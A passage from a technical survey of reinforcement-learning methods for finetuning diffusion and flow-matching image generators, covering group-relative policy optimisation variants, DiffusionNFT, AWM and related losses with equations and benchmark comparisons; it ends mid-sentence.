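REBEL is better evidence for the pairwise loss on images because Gao and colleagues developed and tested it separately. They finetuned a consistency model, which generates images in only a few steps, on the LAION aesthetic score. REBEL improved faster than PPO early in training and reached a similar final score. This result agrees with the near tie between PRDP and DDPO on the animal prompts, but the experiment did not cover a large and varied prompt set.

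Later papers treat PRDP and REBEL as one family, which *Refining Few-Step Text-to-Multiview Diffusion via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reward difference learning. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for one- to four-step generators on this approach, and cites PRDP and REBEL for the claim that it is more stable than a plain policy gradient. Both later papers use a separate squared error at each denoising step, whereas PRDP uses one for the whole trajectory. Their results therefore show that the idea is useful, but do not independently confirm the results of the large PRDP run.

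## How do group comparisons let policy gradients handle large prompt sets?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that computes its baseline from other images generated from the same prompt, as PRDP in effect does. It was first used on language models, including DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. In May 2025, two teams adapted it to image generators as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

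The baseline comes entirely from images the model has just generated, so the program needs no record of a prompt's past scores. The method works even if a prompt comes up only once, which removes DDPO's main difficulty with long prompt lists.

### One round of GRPO

Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe GRPO as a version of PPO in which a comparison within a group replaces the value function. A round goes as follows:

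1. The program draws some prompts, and the current model generates $G$ images for each.
2. The reward function scores every image.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

4. It updates the weights with the clipped objective from PPO, using the same advantage $A_i$ at every denoising step of image $i$, and usually subtracts a KL penalty:

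$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and the reward is 1 minus the counting error divided by four. A group of four images might score like this:

| Giraffes in the image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
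| 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.28. The update makes the first two trajectories more likely and the last two less likely, even though the second image is also wrong.

A group's mean is only an estimate of the prompt's true average, but the error costs little. Before scaling, comparing an image with the average of the $G-1$ others raises the variance of the advantage by a factor of $1+1/(G-1)$, which is 4% for a group of 24. In the earlier example with two prompts, the shared baseline multiplied the same variance by 26. (GRPO includes the image itself in the mean, which only shrinks every difference by a factor of $1-1/G$.)

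The real cost is that each round covers fewer prompts. With groups of 24, a round of 1,152 images covers only 48 prompts.

#### Equal and nearly equal rewards

If all four images show two giraffes, every difference is zero and so is the standard deviation. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all the advantages are zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the group has no effect on the weights, and the time spent generating it is wasted.

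This happens most often with pass-or-fail rewards, on prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, 54% of groups of 12 contain no successes, compared with 29% of groups of 24. Larger groups help with hard prompts but leave room for fewer prompts in each round.

Nearly equal rewards have the opposite effect. PickScores of 0.2203, 0.2202, 0.2201 and 0.2200 produce the same advantages as the giraffe counts because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a difference nobody could see gets as much weight as three missing giraffes. In *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) credit Pref-GRPO with identifying this "illusory advantage". Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with pairwise preferences.

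A simpler remedy would be to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Groups whose scores barely differ would then have little influence, although prompts with widely spread scores would have more.

### Adding randomness to a flow-matching model

GRPO needs the probability of each denoising step, and a flow-matching model normally has no random steps. Its training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$,

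$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,$$

where $t$ now runs continuously from 0 for the image to 1 for pure noise. The network learns the velocity $v$, the expected value of $x_1-x_0$ given $x_t$. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and follows $dx_t=v\,dt$ back to $t=0$.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this sampler does not suit GRPO because step probabilities take a lot of computation for a deterministic flow, and reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. They therefore add noise at each step, with a correction that leaves the marginals (the distributions of $x_t$ at each $t$) unchanged.

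To see how the correction works, let $p_t$ be the density of $x_t$. Random noise of strength $\sigma_t$ spreads the points out and changes the density at the rate

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2p_t=\nabla\cdot\left(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,p_t\,\nabla\log p_t\right).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the effect of a velocity field, so an additional velocity can cancel it. The result is the stochastic differential equation

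$$dx_t=v\,dt+\sigma_t\,dw-\tfrac12\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\,dt,$$

where $dw$ is the random noise. Time runs backwards during generation, so $dt$ is negative and the extra term moves each point towards denser regions. That movement exactly offsets the spreading.

The network does not output $\nabla\log p_t$, but its velocity determines it. Given $x_t$, the expected noise is $x_t+(1-t)v$, and $\nabla\log p_t$ is minus this quantity divided by $t$. The conversion therefore needs no retraining. A step of size $h$ towards the image becomes

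$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt h\,\epsilon ,$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. This is again a Gaussian step with a known mean and variance, so the clipped update works as it did for diffusion models. The KL penalty for a step is also simple:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac h2\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 .$$

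Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a=0.7$ in the main experiments. With ten equal steps, the noise added to each number would have a standard deviation of 0.66 at $t=0.9$, 0.22 at $t=0.5$ and 0.07 at $t=0.1$. In tests on text rendering, $a=0.1$ slowed learning, and values between 0.7 and 1.0 worked about equally well. Higher values added so much noise that they ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

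The two samplers' marginals match exactly only if the velocity is perfect and the steps are infinitely small. Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between the samplers' images with 40 steps, but with 10 noisy steps, colours drifted and fine details blurred.

Finetuning also breaks the match, because the changed velocity no longer has to agree with the density it produces. Most users generate images with the deterministic sampler, so they could lose some of the improvement. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* measured this loss in DDPO runs on ImageReward. In the best run, the score rose from 0.32 to 1.03 with noisy sampling and to 0.92 with deterministic sampling, so deterministic sampling kept about 85% of the gain.

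### Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three tasks, training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Each group had 24 images. The model generated training images in 10 steps instead of the normal 40, which it still used for evaluation. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images look worse, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than the others. Going down to five steps did not consistently speed up training further.

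The training prompts for the GenEval task filled the benchmark's templates with random combinations of objects, excluding test prompts and their reordered versions. For text rendering, GPT-4o generated 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, all for a sign with certain words on it. The third task used PickScore as its reward. The table also shows DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, on the separate DrawBench prompts. The original model's DeQA score is 4.07.

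| Training reward | Task score before | Task score after, with KL penalty | Task score after, without | DeQA, with KL penalty | DeQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore (×100) | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

These are large gains, and the GenEval result is higher than GPT-4o's 0.84. But the GenEval test prompts follow the same templates as the training prompts, and the same detector scores the images for both, so the result alone is weak evidence of performance on other kinds of prompts.

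Without the KL penalty, image quality fell sharply in the runs rewarded by the detector and the text reader, while task scores stayed about the same. Neither reward measures how good a picture looks. Training with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward. In the PickScore run, image quality stayed high without the penalty, but the images became less varied.

Liu and colleagues also compared GRPO with three other ways to learn from the same kind of group:

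- finetuning on the best image only;
- weighting all the images by their rewards;
- a version of DPO that compares the best image with the worst.

GRPO did better than the other methods on both GenEval and PickScore, and online DPO came second. The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, because the online versions of the other methods updated their image-generating model only once every 40 steps.

### DanceGRPO

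In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly aimed to handle large prompt sets. They write that developers of production models mostly relied on DPO and ReFL at the time because policy gradients had been unstable at scale. Their experiments always used more than 10,000 prompts, with 32 prompts per round and 12 images per prompt. They show images from the flow-matching model FLUX after up to 300 rounds. A run of that length draws at most 9,600 different prompts, so a typical prompt would come up about once.

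All 12 images for a prompt start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise added at later steps. If their starting noise differed, an image could score high because of where it started, and the update would credit the denoising steps for it. In video generation, separate starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training. Flow-GRPO trained well even with separate starting noise for each image, so sharing it is probably not essential for still images.

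DanceGRPO also trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps to save computation. In tests on an image version of the video model HunyuanVideo, the first 30% of steps contributed most to learning, but training on those alone worked less well than training on all the steps. DanceGRPO omits the KL penalty by default because leaving it out made little difference in experiments.

#### Comparison with DDPO

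Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with four methods. In separate runs, they used HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, as rewards.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| Online DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL (uses the reward's gradient) | 0.357 | 0.418 |
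| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DanceGRPO gained more than twice as much as DDPO on both rewards and slightly more than ReFL, without using the reward's gradient. On a flow-matching model with added noise, the DDPO-style update diverged every time, while DanceGRPO remained stable.

DanceGRPO's results against DDPO are some of the best evidence that group comparisons help with many prompts, but they don't isolate the effect of the group baseline because the methods differ in two ways. DanceGRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group, whereas it describes DDPO's normalisation as global. It also gives all the images in a group the same starting noise. Flow-GRPO works without shared noise, so the group baseline seems the more likely cause of the improvement.

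The DDPO result on Stable Diffusion is also less severe than the failure in the Google study, which used the same base model and a closely related reward. DDPO still improved the model here, but much less than DanceGRPO did. A shared baseline evidently does not always ruin training on a long prompt list, as the Pinterest study had already shown.

#### Combining rewards

Group normalisation makes it easy to combine rewards with different scales. DanceGRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them:

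$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_i^k-\mu^k}{\sigma^k},$$

where $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$. A score that varies by 0.01 then counts as much as one that varies by 10, and no one has to choose weights to match the scales.

Adding the CLIP score as a second reward helped on FLUX. Training on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561, and the images looked "oily". Training on both rewards raised HPSv2.1 less, to 0.343, but also raised GenEval to 0.687.

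### Credit spread evenly over the steps

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* counts more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed Flow-GRPO. Many address a weakness that GRPO inherited from DDPO. Both methods give every step of a trajectory the same advantage, although some steps affect the result far more than others.

Luo and colleagues estimated how often this credits the wrong step. They used a preference model that can rate unfinished images and compared its ratings of single steps with the final rewards. Of the steps it rated better, 37% belonged to the trajectory with the worse final reward, while 44% of the steps it rated worse belonged to the trajectory with the better one. These figures depend on the preference model, which has its own limitations. When the team used it as the training reward, the finetuned FLUX reached an HPSv2 score of 0.348, compared with 0.365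 for ordinary GRPO.

#### TempFlow-GRPO

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) isolates a step's effect by branching. The sampler runs deterministically up to one chosen step, adds noise there, and finishes deterministically. Branches from the same point differ only because of the noise at that step, so differences in their rewards measure its effect. In a test on 200 prompts with 24 images each, PickScore varied most when noise was added in steps 0 to 2, and hardly at all in steps 6 to 8.

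Ordinary GRPO puts the emphasis in the wrong place. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the size of a step's push on the velocity is proportional to

$$\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)\sqrt{\frac{h(1-t)}{t}} .$$

For equal step sizes, this push is nine times larger at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$, so the late steps, which influence the reward least, get the strongest push. TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each step's loss by the amount of noise added at that step, which is proportional to $\sqrt{h\,t/(1-t)}$. The factors involving $t$ cancel, so the push depends only on the step size.

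TempFlow-GRPO also compares branches only with others that share their starting noise, much as DanceGRPO does. It uses four starting points with six branches each, which gives 24 images per prompt, the same as Flow-GRPO. In this set-up, it reached higher PickScores than Flow-GRPO for the same number of training steps and the same computing time.

#### DenseGRPO

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, estimate the contribution of every step in a single trajectory. From each intermediate state, the program completes the image deterministically and scores it. If $R_t$ is the score of the image completed from $x_t$, the reward for the step from $t$ to $t-1$ is

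$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t .$$

For example, if the scores of the completed images are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the three steps earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2. These rewards add up to 0.3, the total improvement over the image that the starting noise would have produced without added randomness. Measuring against this image also removes the effect of lucky starting noise.

The drawback for black-box training is the number of reward queries. A ten-step trajectory requires 11 scores instead of one, and the program must complete ten extra images. The extra scoring may be acceptable with PickScore but expensive with a commercial model as judge.

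The step rewards also revealed a problem with the noise schedule. At $a=0.7$, almost every late step lowered the reward, so the comparisons were mostly between larger and smaller losses. DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise level separately for each step to better balance increases and decreases in reward.

#### Updating several steps together

Luo and colleagues leave the final reward as it is and treat several consecutive steps as one action. A chunk of $n$ steps gets a single ratio, the geometric mean of its steps' ratios:

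$$\rho_{\text{chunk}}=\left(\prod_{t\in\text{chunk}}\rho_t\right)^{1/n}.$$

The method groups steps into chunks in which the image is changing in a similar way. All the steps in a chunk have the same weight in the update and reach the clipping limit together. This evens out erratic differences between steps but does not identify the useful ones.

The team trained FLUX with several methods under the same settings, using groups of 12 and HPSv3 as the reward. The original model scored 13.80, Flow-GRPO 14.90, DanceGRPO 15.08 and the chunk method 15.24. An optional rule that selects noisier chunks more often raised the chunk method's score to 15.37. The paper's claim of "up to 43%" more improvement is based on comparing this version with Flow-GRPO. Without this rule, the chunk method gained only about 12% more than DanceGRPO.

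This lead is small and should be interpreted with caution. Fixed chunks of four steps did no better than DanceGRPO, at 15.08. Ten reviewers also chose the best of three images for each of 40 prompts. They picked DanceGRPO's image 27.5% of the time and the two chunk versions' images 35% and 37.5% of the time. If the images were equally good, each would have been picked 33.3% of the time.

### The cost of sampling

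Ordinary GRPO discards its images after each round, and generating them takes much of the computing time. MixGRPO (2025) adds noise in only part of the trajectory and takes deterministic steps in the rest. Only the noisy steps have probabilities, so the policy gradient can skip the deterministic ones. MixGRPO scored 15.13 in the comparison on FLUX, so restricting the noise did not reduce the gain.

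*OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses good images from earlier rounds. It stores the best trajectory of a group, with at most one for each prompt, and gradually lowers the stored reward so that newer trajectories can replace older ones. Some groups then contain $G-1$ new images and one stored image. This helps with hard prompts, because a stored success gives the group unequal rewards even if all the new images fail.

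The stored trajectory comes from an older model, so its contribution needs a correction. Putting the old model's probabilities directly into the clipped ratio made clipping remove more than 40% of the stored samples. OP-GRPO instead multiplies the loss by a separate ratio for the whole trajectory and uses the clipped ratio only for changes since the start of the current round, which reduced the share of stored samples removed to 11.8%. OP-GRPO also regenerates the last few steps with the current model, because the noise there is so small that the probability ratios are unreliable.

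On Flow-GRPO's three tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final scores in an average of 34.2% of the training steps. On GenEval, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 after 1,020 steps, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. The final scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95, so the benefit is mainly faster training.

However, the correction is incomplete because it treats a stored trajectory as a random sample from the older model, when the program actually kept it for having the highest reward in its group. Replay also reuses old prompts, which take places in the round that could have gone to new ones. The published tests do not show how well replay works when the prompt list is so long that most prompts would otherwise come up only once.

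### Clipping ratios that tend to fall below one

Clipping should limit good and bad samples about equally, but the ratios have a bias. Suppose that an update moves the mean of a step by $d$ standard deviations, measured over all the numbers in the image together, in a direction unrelated to the noise that the sampler drew. The log-ratio is then

$$\log\rho=d\,z-\frac{d^2}{2},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. The average of $\rho$ is exactly 1, but most values are lower. The ratio exceeds 1 in 31% of cases when $d=1$ and in only 16% when $d=2$.

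The upper limit therefore restrains steps with a positive advantage too rarely, and the lower limit restrains steps with a negative advantage too easily. The bias also varies along the trajectory. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal steps, the same change in velocity produces a $d$ nine times larger at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$, so a single clip range cannot suit both.

According to the OP-GRPO paper, GRPO-Guard addresses this problem by normalising the ratios and reweighting the gradients of different steps, so that clipping works as intended and the model does not over-optimise the reward. This matters most in runs without a KL penalty, such as DanceGRPO's, where clipping is the main protection against excessive updates.

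## Can training do without the probabilities of the sampling steps?

Flow-GRPO's policy gradient needs a probability for every denoising step, so it adds noise to a sampler that works better without it. Two methods from September 2025, DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), don't need these probabilities. Like Flow-GRPO, they generate several images per prompt, score them and compare each score with the group's average. They then discard the denoising trajectories and train on the finished images with the ordinary flow-matching loss, moving the model towards good images and away from bad ones.

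Both mainly change training time, reaching Flow-GRPO's scores several times faster in published tests. They keep the group baseline, so there is no obvious reason for them to handle a long prompt list better or worse than GRPO does.

### From finished images back to noise

A round of training goes as follows:

1. As in GRPO, the program generates a group of images for each prompt and subtracts the group's mean from each score. The images can come from a slightly older copy of the model.
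2. For each finished image $x_0$, the program draws fresh noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two into $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$.
3. The network predicts the velocity at $x_t$. The target is $\epsilon-x_0$, as in the original training, and the score decides whether the update moves the prediction towards this target or away from it.

Researchers call this mixing the forward process and generation the reverse process, hence the name forward-process methods.

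The program needs to store only the finished image and its score. This saves little storage for still images, but *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on video models, lists the need to store whole trajectories as a key limitation of DDPO-style training at high resolution.

Training can also use any kind of sampler, including the deterministic kind that most users run. Using the same sampler in training and deployment avoids the drop in performance that DDPO-trained models showed when switched from noisy to deterministic sampling. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) got better results with deterministic samplers than with noisy ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise in the image. With AWM, the choice of sampler made little difference.

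### How DiffusionNFT learns from bad images

DiffusionNFT first converts each raw score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The mean is over the images of the same prompt. $Z$ can be the standard deviation of all rewards, which avoids the exaggerated advantages that GRPO can produce by scaling each group separately.

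The theory treats $r$ as the probability that an image belongs to an imaginary set of good images. This splits the old model's distribution into a positive part proportional to $r\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a negative part proportional to $(1-r)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$. Each part has its own ideal velocity, $v^+$ and $v^-$. At any noisy state, the old velocity is a weighted average of the two:

$$v_{\text{old}}=\alpha\,v^+ +(1-\alpha)\,v^-,$$

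where $\alpha$ is the probability that the noisy state came from a good image. The direction from the old model to the positive one is therefore the same as the direction from the negative model to the old one.

#### The mirror image in the loss

Training separate positive and negative networks would be expensive. DiffusionNFT trains one network $v_\theta$ and defines both velocities from it:

$$v_\theta^{+}=v_{\text{old}}+\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v_\theta^{-}=v_{\text{old}}-\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}).$$

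The implicit negative model is a mirror image of the positive one, reflected through the old model. (Here $\beta$ sets the size of the move and is not the weight of a KL penalty.) The loss for one image, with target $v=\epsilon-x_0$, is

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^{-}-v\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that, for one component of the velocity, half of the images behind a noisy state are good, with a target of 1.2, and half are bad, with a target of 0.8. The old model predicts the average, 1.0. Training on a good image moves $v_\theta$ towards 1.2. Training on a bad image moves the reflection of $v_\theta$ around the old prediction, $2.0-v_\theta$, towards 0.8, which also moves $v_\theta$ towards 1.2. Ordinary imitation of the bad image would pull the prediction down to 0.8.

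With $\beta=0.1$, the same images would move the model toward a prediction of 3.0, ten times as far from the old model's prediction. Smaller values of $\beta$ raise the reward faster but make training less stable, and Zheng and colleagues use either 1 or 0.1.

#### Why the reward should rise

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any velocity, the loss has its minimum at

$$v_{\text{old}}+\frac2\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,(v^+-v_{\text{old}}).$$

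$\Delta$ is also the covariance between $r$ and the target velocity over all the finished images that could have produced the noisy state. If higher-scoring images tend to have a larger target velocity at that state, the predicted velocity increases.

This connects DiffusionNFT to the optimum that PRDP aims for. Multiplying the old model's probabilities by $\exp(s\,r)$ for a small $s$ changes the velocity by $s\Delta$ and raises the average of $r$ by $s$ times the variance of $r$. DiffusionNFT's update therefore points toward that reweighted model, without using the reward's gradient or the probability of any image.

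Zheng and colleagues prove only that the positive model has a higher average reward than the old one. Reaching exactly that model would require a different $\beta$ at each noisy state. A fixed $\beta$ can overshoot, as the prediction of 3.0 shows. In practice, training takes only small steps towards the target before it draws new images.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

AWM gets to a similar update from the policy gradient. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, treat the whole image as one action instead of treating each denoising step as an action. The policy gradient then needs the log-probability of the finished image, and they replace it with a bound computed from the flow-matching loss. When each batch serves for only one update, the gradient is that of

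$$A\,w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta\,w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 .$$

$A$ is the group-relative advantage, $w(t)$ weights the noise levels, and the second term penalizes moving away from a reference model. In the published runs, the reference was a moving average of the model being trained. The network learns to fit an image better if its advantage is positive and worse if it is negative.

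On its own, the loss for a bad image has no minimum, because the error can grow indefinitely. Fresh samples and the penalty limit that growth. DiffusionNFT's loss always has a minimum because both of its squared errors have positive weights.

#### DDPO as denoising with noisier targets

Xue, Ge and colleagues also explain why DDPO might learn slowly. A policy gradient on a denoising step pulls the network's prediction towards the next recorded state, which is only slightly less noisy than the current one, and much of the difference between the two is fresh noise. AWM instead uses the finished image as its target.

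They prove that, in an idealised setting, raising the probability of the recorded steps has the same optimum as ordinary denoising training. For a given finished image and noisy state, the noisy target averages out to the clean one. The expected update is therefore the same, up to a positive factor for each noise level, but DDPO's has extra variance. If the current state is at time $t$ and the next at time $s$, the extra variance per number is

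$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)} .$$

For a step from $t=0.5$ to $s=0.4$, the extra variance is 3.2. By comparison, the clean target's own variance would be 2 if the numbers in an image were independent standard Gaussians, and real images are more predictable than that. For a step from 0.5 to 0.49, the extra variance is 48, although a trajectory with such short steps has ten times as many to average over.

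The team tested the effect of noisy targets without rewards by training small image generators from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. Noisy targets gave consistently worse images under the same settings. This supports the variance argument, but it doesn't show how much of AWM's speed in reward finetuning comes from cleaner targets.

The proof also assumes that the sampler adds as much noise as the forward process does. According to the formulas in the *DiffusionNFT* paper, this corresponds to $a=\sqrt2$ in Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, but Flow-GRPO uses $a=0.7$. The equivalence therefore describes Flow-GRPO only approximately.

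### More than imitating the best samples

Both methods resemble reward-weighted regression, which also trains on finished images with the ordinary denoising loss. But the weights in reward-weighted regression are never negative, so the worst image in a group still gets a small weight and the model learns to imitate it. An average image gets an average weight, so the model spends much of its training copying its own typical output. An average image has no net effect in AWM, where its advantage is zero, or in DiffusionNFT, where its two pulls cancel.

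When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of DiffusionNFT's loss that uses negative examples, the reward collapsed almost at once. This is surprising because training on the positive part alone should in theory also raise the reward, and similar methods work well for language models. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) applies the same two-part loss to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval.

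### How much faster than Flow-GRPO?

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time across four tasks. Each run finetuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward, with Flow-GRPO's usual group size and ten sampling steps. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached a score of 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

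Flow-GRPO used classifier-free guidance in that comparison, and DiffusionNFT did not. Leaving guidance out saves computation, because the network runs once per step instead of twice. It also gives the model a much worse start, with a GenEval score of 0.24 instead of 0.63. A separate comparison started both methods without guidance:

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO: score (iterations) | DiffusionNFT: score (iterations) |
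|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 (4,000) | 0.98 (1,000) |
| Text accuracy | 0.96 (1,000) | 0.97 (150) |
| PickScore | 23.62 (4,000) | 24.03 (2,000) |

DiffusionNFT still scored slightly higher, with between half and one-seventh as many iterations. Flow-GRPO did better on GenEval without guidance than with it, so dropping guidance, rather than the new loss, probably explains part of the largest speed-ups.

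AWM also trains without guidance. The published comparison counts GPU-hours, again with a single reward per run:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.89 in 415.9 h | 0.92 in 21.8 h | 19.1× |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956.1 h | 23.11 in 27.6 h | 34.7× |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.95 in 343.6 h | 0.95 in 40.3 h | 8.5× |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339.2 h | 23.08 in 49.8 h | 6.8× |

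Xue, Ge and colleagues report a 16.5-fold speed-up on GenEval, although a figure caption in the same paper gives it as 8-fold. AWM's sampler took 14 steps, but training used only six noise levels per image, another saving that has little to do with the variance of the targets. An AWM run of 992 hours raised PickScore to 24.03, higher than Flow-GRPO reached in a similar time.

Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, in stages and with 40 sampling steps. It reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 23.80 on PickScore. Three Flow-GRPO models, each trained and scored on just one of these rewards, had reached 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50. The combined model also improved on scorers it had not trained on. Its ImageReward score, for example, was 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance. This run shows that the method can combine rewards, but it doesn't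 support a claim about speed because the number of rewards and the sampling steps differ.

### The missing likelihood ratio

Clipping and batch reuse both depend on a likelihood ratio, which GRPO can compute exactly for each recorded step. The ratio is hard to obtain for the finished image of a flow-matching model. Nahim and colleagues note that obtaining it often requires differentiating through the sampler, or using an approximation or a different objective.

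AWM estimates the ratio from the change in the flow-matching loss, averaged over a few random noise levels. The estimate is rough because it comes from a bound on the likelihood, and because the team replaced the noise-level weights that the bound requires with others that worked better in practice. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* that such estimates are biased and have high variance.

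The objection barely applies to AWM's main runs, because they make one update per batch and the ratio is therefore exactly 1. It matters for a variant that sampled from an older copy of the model and corrected for the difference. That variant learned well but ended slightly lower than the main runs.

DiffusionNFT uses no ratio at all, and controls stability by letting the sampling model follow the trained one gradually:

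$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta .$$

The reward rose quickly and then collapsed with $\eta=0$, while learning was slow with $\eta=0.9$. Zheng and colleagues therefore raise $\eta$ gradually, to 0.5 in most runs and to 0.999 for text accuracy, where training was unstable. Weighting the noise levels to emphasize nearly clean images also caused a collapse. The method is simpler than GRPO in principle, but someone applying it to a new reward may still have to tune these settings.

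*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows DiffusionNFT producing images with white backgrounds, which the paper treats as reward hacking. Adding an adaptive KL penalty reduced the problem while keeping the reward high.

### One loss for the family

Choi and colleagues show that several of these methods are versions of one loss, which they call reward-based velocity matching (RVM):

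$$\tfrac12\,q\,\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,b\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2 .$$

The weight $q$ comes from the reward and can be negative, while $b$ sets how strongly the network is kept close to an anchor model. DiffusionNFT corresponds to $q=2r-1$ and $b=\beta-q$, with a moving average of the model as the anchor. AWM sets $q$ to its advantage and keeps $b$ constant. Choi and colleagues conclude that the important choices are the reward and the anchor.

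The image experiment with RVM is hard to interpret. On a text-rendering task with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), RVM reached an accuracy of 0.95, DiffusionNFT 0.93, Flow-GRPO 0.92 and AWM 0.80. But AWM had reached 0.96 in its own paper, and its update is the same as RVM's when both use the same weights and anchor, so differences in the settings must explain the gap. RVM also beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore and HPSv2.1, but it had been trained on both, while the Flow-GRPO figures match those of a model trained on text accuracy alone.

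The larger experiments are on video. RVM finetuned Wan2.1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in 90 rounds and about 525 GPU-hours. Choi and colleagues estimate 6,171 GPU-hours for DanceGRPO, by extrapolating measured times to 220 rounds of 512 videos. For the same number of videos per round, RVM took about 40% as many GPU-hours as DanceGRPO, so most of the twelvefold difference comes from RVM's fewer rounds and smaller batches.

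On VBench, a benchmark of video quality, RVM scored 84.13, DiffusionNFT 82.95 and DanceGRPO 79.46. The original model scored 76.02 without guidance and 83.10 with it. RVM therefore scored about one point higher than the original model with guidance, which is how that model is normally used, but the finetuned model no longer needs guidance.

"Scaling" here means training larger generators with less compute, not training on more prompts. The total compute corresponds to 90 rounds of 256 videos, or about 23,000 videos. Since each prompt was used for several videos, the run can have used at most a few thousand different prompts.

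### Regularising with data

NVIDIA's DDRL, short for data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning, keeps the probabilities of the sampling steps and uses the ordinary denoising loss only to limit drift. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, minimise

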